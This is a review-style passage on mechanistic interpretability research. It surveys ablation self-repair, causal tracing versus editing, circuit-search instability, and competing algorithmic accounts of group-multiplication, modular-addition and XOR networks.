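In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They found compensation for many heads in the later layers of several model families. Compensation appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or feedforward layer could respond.

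Normalization can also offset part of an ablation's effect. Before the last step, a transformer divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's size. Removing a part usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining parts count for more. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 of the right answer's logit of 10. If removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to scale up the rest by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has changed what it does.

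Rushing and Nanda estimated, as a rough indication only, that normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers. Much of the remaining compensation came from a few neurons, mostly erasing neurons. In Llama-7B, a single one of the final layer's 11,008 neurons often offset more than a tenth of the ablated head's contribution. Different prompts involved different neurons, and the amount of compensation varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the lost contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism could explain all this, and warned that some of the compensation may be a side effect of ablation putting the network into states it never enters in normal operation.

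Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of compensation exactly, on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Their score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. When they ablate the heads that copy the right name, the fall in the score is

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. R is what the model regains because certain heads that suppress the right name do so less after the ablation. B is the net change in the contributions of all other parts, and N is the effect of normalization. When the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. R accounted for 0.32 of this, B for 0.51, and N for the remaining 0.14 or so, about a seventh of the total.

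They then tested whether the responding heads caused the compensation by repeating the ablation with those heads held at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The table shows three of the six Pythia models they tested. A negative fall means that the score rose.

| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed (D) | Fall in score (H) | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
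|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablation seemed to do no harm, but when the other heads were held fixed so they could not respond, the score fell by almost the full contribution removed. This is strong evidence that specific heads do most of the compensating. In the larger models, the score fell by more than the contribution removed when the other heads were held fixed. Responses in these models still protected the score, but they restored less of it overall.

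The two measures of importance differed far more in the three smallest of the six models than in the three largest. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the score in the smallest model, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so the score can recover more when an ablation weakens their suppression. Much of the research on compensation used small models and may overstate how misleading ablation is in large ones, though Gupta and colleagues tested only this one task.

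The network can also compensate when the damaged heads stay active. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the score fell by only 0.54.

### A response to damage or part of normal operation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a network that compensate for damage are doing what they always do, not detecting a loss and reacting to it as the term "self-repair" suggests. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of its preference for the right answer. They varied how strongly these core neurons signaled that answer, on a scale called λ. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching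 statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two and favors neither answer.

They measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right answer at different values of λ. If a part were a backup that switched on after a loss, its contribution should stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise. Most followed a line instead:

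E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant for each direction and type of statement, and γ measures how the direction responds to the core neurons. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. For example, a direction with own = 0 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1.5 normally and 0 when the core signal disappears, which is the erasure row in the first table.

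On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup Wang and colleagues saw came from heads that normally oppose the signal and stop when it disappears. A negative slope doesn't prove this, because the backup row fits a line too. With own = 1.5 and γ = −1.5, a head contributes nothing normally and 1.5 when the signal disappears. The line shows that the response is gradual, but a researcher also needs the head's normal contribution to know whether it was opposing anything. Ahmad and colleagues show this opposition for several neurons in the true-or-false task. They chose their 81 directions because these promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the share with negative slopes may differ in the rest of the network.

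Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because their figure is a share of a head's direct contribution rather than of the compensation. The interventions also differ, since swapping in a value from a matching statement doesn't necessarily shrink the running total much.

Evidence of compensation also comes from undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the running total on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The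 pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew as training continued, so the models learned it.

This supports the view that much compensation is ordinary computation that ablation happens to expose. Ordinary computation can't be the only explanation, because GPT-2 has backup heads even though it lacks the pattern between neighboring layers.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Compensation involves a change in the network after an ablation, but two methods can also disagree about which layer matters without any such change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this kind of disagreement when they compared locating a fact with editing it.

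The method they used to locate facts is causal tracing. A model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers for one token, leaves the noise everywhere else, and measures how far the probability recovers:

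tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − p(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect shows that those activations carry information about the answer.

The editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one feedforward layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its developers chose the layer by averaging tracing results over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could also guide this choice for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and edited each to a false answer at several layers in turn. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

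Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there, although they should be if tracing finds where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

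ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Much was left to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relation between tracing results and editing success was clearest when the goal was to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is the goal most similar to tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

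One interpretation is that tracing locates information about the answer during a normal run, while editing tests where a change can override that answer. Suppose tracing identifies layer 16, which adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 5 to the logit for "Paris" can still make the model answer "Paris", because both amounts are added to the same running total. The edit works without changing layer 16, and the tracing result remains correct.

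Hase and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. This would explain why edits work at almost any layer. They find the idea surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. Later layers need the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters. They leave the question open.

The result also weakens a common way of confirming that a part of a model is responsible for a behavior, which is to edit that part and check whether the behavior changes. If the same edit would have worked at many other layers, its success is little evidence that researchers found the right part.

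### Running the same circuit search twice

A disagreement between two methods is hard to interpret without knowing how much each method's own results vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for circuit searches. Such a search scores every connection in the network on many prompts, averages each connection's scores, and keeps the most important connections.

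A researcher can calculate a connection's exact score for one prompt and one replacement value by replacing the connection's signal with that value and measuring the output. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact scores across prompts was about half their mean. A connection may matter more in some sentences than in others, so this variation isn't error. Exact scores take too long to calculate for large networks, so most searches use gradients to estimate them. The standard deviation of one popular estimate was often larger than its mean, so the approximation had added more variation.

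Méloux and colleagues then measured how this affects the finished circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the total number of distinct connections in the two. The average was 0.56, which is about what two circuits of 20 connections each would score if they shared 14.

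Generating new datasets (0.79) or paraphrasing the prompts (0.80) gave higher overlap than resampling the original prompts with repeats. A large set resampled this way contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so each search used fewer different sentences.

Changing the search's settings made a bigger difference. On a task where the instruction-tuned Llama model must complete a range of years with a later year, one version of the search found 28 connections and another found 10. They shared only 3, an overlap of 0.086. Because the circuits differ so much in size, the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger one had contained all of the smaller one. Yet the two reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%. On the Mary and John task, two settings gave circuits that shared only one connection, but both circuits disagreed with the full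 model on 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

This instability could mean that several circuits are equally valid, or just that the search needs more data or a better approximation. Méloux and colleagues stress that they can't tell which from their results. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled datasets is above 0.8. Their measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail this test because of minor connections even if its most important ones always recur.

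### Changing the type of ablation

The same circuit can score differently depending on how researchers remove the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with its average output on similar sentences that had three unrelated names. They didn't set the outputs to zero because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the need for a name, and removes the information about which name is right. With this replacement, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

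Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated single connections instead of whole heads, replaced ablated outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average, or ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below zero, meaning it favored the wrong name.

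The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. Averaging these differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real circuit, whose scores varied widely from prompt to prompt.

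Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a written program, so its workings were known exactly. At each position in a text, it calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries information about position, which is the same for every text. Replacing its signal with the signal from another text therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the calculation. The connection thus belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic searches failed to find the right circuit in this network. Those searches replaced signals with ones from other texts, but they had been graded against the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit for replacement instead, all three searches found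 it perfectly.

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows why zero can be a strange choice for a single neuron. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its counterpart, setting it to v puts it at

λ = (2v − a − a′)/(a − a′)

Suppose the neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to 1 gives λ = −1, but setting it to 0 gives λ = −2. Zeroing the neuron pushes it twice as far from the midpoint as a real false statement would, so it does more than remove the neuron's information. For another pair of statements with values of 3 and 2, zeroing gives λ = −5. The same ablation is therefore much stronger on some prompts than on others, which may explain part of the variation in compensation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

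## Two algorithms proposed for one group-multiplication network

Researchers have disagreed even about how networks far smaller than a language model work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describe different algorithms for the same network design, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on the same group-multiplication task.

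### The task and three ideas from group theory

A permutation rearranges objects. Applying two permutations in a row gives another permutation, called their product. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. The same swaps in the other order give CAB, so the order matters.

The network takes two permutations of five objects, x and y, and is trained to output their product xy, where y is applied first. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The output weights turn the neurons' values into a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. Training uses only some of the pairs, but the network eventually gets the others right too, so it has not just memorized the training answers.

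The two accounts use three ideas:

- A *subgroup* is a set of permutations whose products all stay within the set. Of the 24 permutations of four objects, six leave the fourth object in place, and so does any product of those six.
- A *coset* is the result of combining every member of a subgroup with the same extra permutation. If we follow each of those six with a swap of the first and fourth places, we get the six permutations that put the fourth object first. The cosets of this subgroup sort all 24 permutations by where the fourth object ends up.
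- A *representation* gives each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. If we put three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

For five objects, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the 4 × 4 matrices form what is called the standard representation. The simplest useful representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

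### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. The input weights turn x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden neurons multiply these to get ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate answer z, the output weights calculate the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z.

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, z⁻¹ undoes xy, so the result is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation.

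The evidence covered every stage of the proposed algorithm. In the researchers' main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for over 99.9% of the variation in the input weights. The traces predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and keeping only this part of the logits reduced the network's loss by 70%. The researchers could also recover the product's matrix in the standard representation almost exactly from the hidden activations. Removing the directions that carried this matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) did not change the loss. Networks trained on six other groups showed similar patterns.

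Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain the middle step, the multiplication. They worked out how neurons that add and clip can multiply two signs, but not how they multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The product's matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that handled the standard representation. Another 12.1% matched none of the three matrices, and the researchers suggested that it was a by-product of the multiplication.

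### The case for cosets

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it is just multiplication of 1 and −1. They argued that neurons test which coset the product belongs to. Their simplest example is a neuron that adds the sign of x to minus the sign of y:

| x | y | Total | Neuron's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
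| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

An output of 2 means that the product is odd, but an output of 0 can occur with either an odd or an even product. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active only in the last row, so the two neurons together determine the product's parity. Every network the team trained had at least two sign neurons.

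Other neurons test where an object ends up. One example checks whether object 5 finishes in first place, using these numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if y moves object 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if x moves the object in this place to first | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If y moves object 5 to place 2 and x moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. The numbers cancel exactly when the two places match, which means object 5 ends in place 1. If the neuron is active, object 5 must have ended somewhere else, so the output weights can favor the permutations that do this. There are 25 combinations of an object and a final place, and ruling out enough of them leaves one permutation.

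Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. By their measure, the values of over 99% of neurons clustered by coset, usually with almost no variation within a coset. Removing the neurons that did not cluster left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

Coset tests could also explain the logits. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that xy and z put in the same place, minus 1. A network that counts the coset tests on which xy and z agree would produce the same pattern without multiplying any matrices, so we can't use the logits to tell which account is right.

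The strongest evidence seemed to be a set of interventions, which all turned out as predicted. If neurons rely on cancellation, reversing the sign of one input's numbers should ruin the network's performance, but reversing both should not harm it. Replacing the clipping step with an absolute value should improve performance, because each neuron would then respond to negative totals as well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later ran the same tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 53). Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

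| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' numbers | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Use an absolute value instead of clipping | 100% | 99.88% |

Taking the absolute value also reduced the loss on both tasks. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly, because networks that work differently also pass them.

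### The vectors both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. They found that the weights contain a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices merely permute. For the standard representation, these are the five evenly spaced points. If v and w are two of these points and a is a fixed direction, a neuron has these weights, up to scale:

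- number added for x: v · ρ(x)a
- number added for y: −a · ρ(y)w
- output weight for z: −v · ρ(z)w

A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of v and w, and all these neurons use the same a.

This accounts for both earlier observations. Multiplying a matrix by a fixed vector on each side gives a weighted sum of its entries, so each neuron's numbers come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The numbers also cluster by coset, because ρ(y) can only move w to one of the five points. All 24 permutations that move w to the same point add the same number, and they form a coset.

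It also explains why the numbers in the object-5 neuron cancel. If the five points lie at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along the direction a, the number for x is one of these positions and the number for y is the negative of one of them. The two rows of the earlier table are the same five measurements with opposite signs.

Neither observation implies the other. The numbers 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would also cluster by coset, but they include an added constant, which belongs to a different representation. The trace is a sum of matrix entries but does not cluster by coset. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's numbers for one input have both properties only if they come from a set of permuted vectors. The earlier accounts still did not describe how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, or how neurons relate to one another.

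Those relationships show how the network finds the answer. The score for a candidate z depends on where the points end up after undoing y, applying z and then undoing x. If z is right, every point returns to where it started. Otherwise some points change places, and the score, which is the sum of the 25 contributions, falls by the total distance that points have risen along a. Exchanging the points at 4 and 2 lowers the score by 2, and exchanging those at 4 and −4 lowers it by 8. If the five positions are all different, any rearrangement makes at least one point rise, so the right answer always has the highest score. The network never needs to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

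The finding also explained why networks learn the standard representation much more often than a second one, which negates the standard matrices for odd permutations. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the two to be about equally common because both use 4 × 4 matrices. Negating a matrix flips its output to the opposite point, so the second representation needs a set of ten vectors instead of five, and a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

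### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method called compact proofs. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. The program works in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find the margin by which the idealized network's logit for the right answer exceeds all the others.
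3. Calculate how much of this margin the real network could lose by differing from the idealized one.
4. Count the pairs whose margin is larger than the possible loss.

If the margin is 10 and the real network can lose at most 7 of it, the real network's answer must be correct. If it could lose 12, the program can't guarantee that the answer is correct, though it may be.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how it works. A useful explanation should give a bound close to that accuracy with less work. Under Wu and colleagues' account, the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so the idealized network has the same margin for every pair, and one run is enough to find that margin. Their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the time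 spent finding the explanation.

They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Their account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for all 100, and the researchers could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the proof was poor. The coset account leaves many weights unspecified, so the program had to use worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues also had to turn its proponents' informal description into a program themselves, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

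The other 55 networks had low bounds even though checking every pair gave an average accuracy of 100%, so the account, or the proof based on it, was not enough to guarantee that accuracy. When Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their account. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, some combinations of v and w were missing. The 55 networks that did fit the account had an average bound of 91.7%, and about ten of them had bounds below 95%.

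Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had observed. Those properties are therefore compatible with at least two ways of computing the answer, one of which nobody yet understands. Wu and colleagues say they found this gap only because their proofs kept failing. The gap is larger for some other groups. When they trained networks on the even permutations of five objects, 78% did not fit the explanation.

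### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns addition modulo a number, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda and others had earlier found that a small transformer places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles, a method later called the clock algorithm. Adding angles is the same as multiplying rotation matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues presented their account of permutations as a generalization of this method.

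In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks use a different algorithm, which also places the numbers on a circle but then averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie toward 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. To get the sum, the network therefore has to find which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza it is in.

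The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, because the two ends of a line stand for the same answer. Two neurons can calculate an absolute value together if one clips negative inputs to zero and the other clips positive inputs to zero.

For numbers a and b and a candidate answer c, the two algorithms produce these logits:

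clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of numbers around the circle. When c is the correct answer, the clock's logit is always 1, while the pizza's shrinks as a and b move apart. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center and the logit is zero. On a clock face, for example, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 6 and 12, but the two pairs have different sums. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings. In one network trained on addition modulo 59, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

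That network had fixed, uniform attention. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits on each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the logit of the right answer varies among input pairs whose two numbers are the same distance apart. A score of 0 means that distance alone determines the logit. This network scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. As the researchers replaced more of the uniform attention with ordinary attention, the trained networks changed from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

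As with the permutations, part of the calculation remained unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the outputs of the pizza network's feedforward layer for every input, which confirmed what the layer does, but did not explain how it produces those outputs.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both circuits are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

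A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order. A neuron is active when the answer falls on one arc of a circle, and that arc is an approximate coset. Arcs from several circles can together identify the answer, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In networks with up to four layers, the team could replace neurons with fitted waves, often without losing accuracy. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which does have useful cosets, tended to use frequencies that matched those cosets exactly.

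This broader definition covers networks that the original coset account can't, such as those trained on addition modulo 53. But it is less specific about each network, since McCracken and colleagues accept that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry out the same general algorithm. Two researchers can therefore agree about a network's algorithm and still disagree about its circuit. McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander and colleagues' results for their claim to cover permutations, and they did not test the many groups in between.

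Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the circuits themselves are the same. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and studied the neurons of each frequency together. In the clock network, the values entering these neurons filled a disc, as in the pizza network, rather than forming the circle expected if the network had already added the angles. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in these values. The clock network's neurons also responded more strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

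The clock and pizza accounts predict different shapes, so inspecting the network can distinguish them. Not all competing explanations can be distinguished this way. The disc is strong evidence that this network does not add angles before its hidden layer. But both networks have the disc, so it doesn't by itself explain why distance affects the final logits much more in one than in the other. Zhong and colleagues measured the output, while the disc appears at an earlier stage, and two networks can process the same disc differently afterward.

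## Many valid circuits in one small XOR network

Researchers could test the clock and pizza accounts against each other because the two predict different shapes inside the network. Sometimes no such test is available. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched very small networks almost exhaustively for explanations that met the field's standards, and found tens of thousands in a network with only six hidden neurons.

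### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

Another is to check separately for the two cases in which the answer is 1:

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
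|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas always give the same answer, so only the intermediate values can show which one a network uses.

### Two searches and their standards

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways.

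On the first route, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and requiring these values to match the gate's output.

In the second approach, they started with a formula and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which copy a value from one run into another. Suppose the inputs are (0, 0), and we replace the value of "A OR B" with its value for (1, 0). That value changes from 0 to 1 while "NOT (A AND B)" stays at 1, so the first formula now returns 1. If a neuron holds "A OR B", copying its activation from the (1, 0) run should make the network return 1 too. A placement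 passes only if the network and the formula agree for every such swap.

On the first route, the researchers found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. They tried only two formulas on the second route, and both passed, with 159 valid placements between them.

When the searches were repeated on many networks trained to compute a single logic gate, the median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It went from 38 to 910,000 on the first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the second. The first-route figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement.

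Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Some untrained networks with random weights happened to compute a gate, and these also had several explanations.

### When explanations are incompatible

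Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it. In the model y = (a + b)x, data can determine that a + b is 5, but not whether a is 2 or 3. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A detailed description and a coarse one are therefore not incompatible.

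This definition includes more than strict contradictions. Two circuits can each compute XOR alone, and the researchers who found them contradict each other only if each claims that theirs is the circuit the network uses. Méloux and colleagues point out that papers often imply this by writing about "the circuit" for a task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of the problem. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between candidate explanations, and the main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior, and the main remedy is to run interventions that better distinguish between them. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the XOR network, the list would have 45,543 entries, so researchers would need a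 way to group them.

### Demanding stricter standards

The interchange test is stricter than checking whether a circuit gives the right answers. In another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues found 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations, but only four of 56 candidate formulas passed the interchange test, in a total of 12 placements. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the first allowed more types of gate, but the stricter test still left more than one explanation.

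The test also depends on how freely researchers may transform the activations before swapping them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the transformation is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. They reached a perfect score on the Mary and John task with language models whose weights were random. The test is informative only if researchers first assume something about how networks encode information, for example that the encoding is linear.

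Another way to be stricter is to require a circuit with no unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four grades of this standard. Its example network has six parts, which output B, A, A, A XOR B, A XOR B, and 0. The network combines all six with XOR, so the duplicates cancel and the final output is B.

| Standard | A circuit that passes |
|---|---|
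| At least one part is essential | The first five parts |
| Every part is essential | B, A and A |
| No group of parts can be removed | A and A XOR B |
| No smaller circuit works | B |

Five circuits pass the third standard: B alone, and the four pairs that combine one copy of A with one copy of A XOR B. Of these, only B alone passes the fourth. But if the network had three copies of B instead of one, its output would still be B, and each copy alone would pass the fourth standard. Similarly, either of two neurons in the second XOR network can hold "A OR B", so the placements come in pairs of equal size.

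### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the assumptions under which their evidence singles out one explanation. As they put it, "Validation is not identification." Finding that a circuit computes XOR without error validates it. To conclude that the network uses this circuit, a researcher must also assume that no other circuit would pass the same test, which is false in a network with 85 circuits that pass.

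They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They also checked whether ten well-known papers already do this. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions it needed, and three more did so partially.

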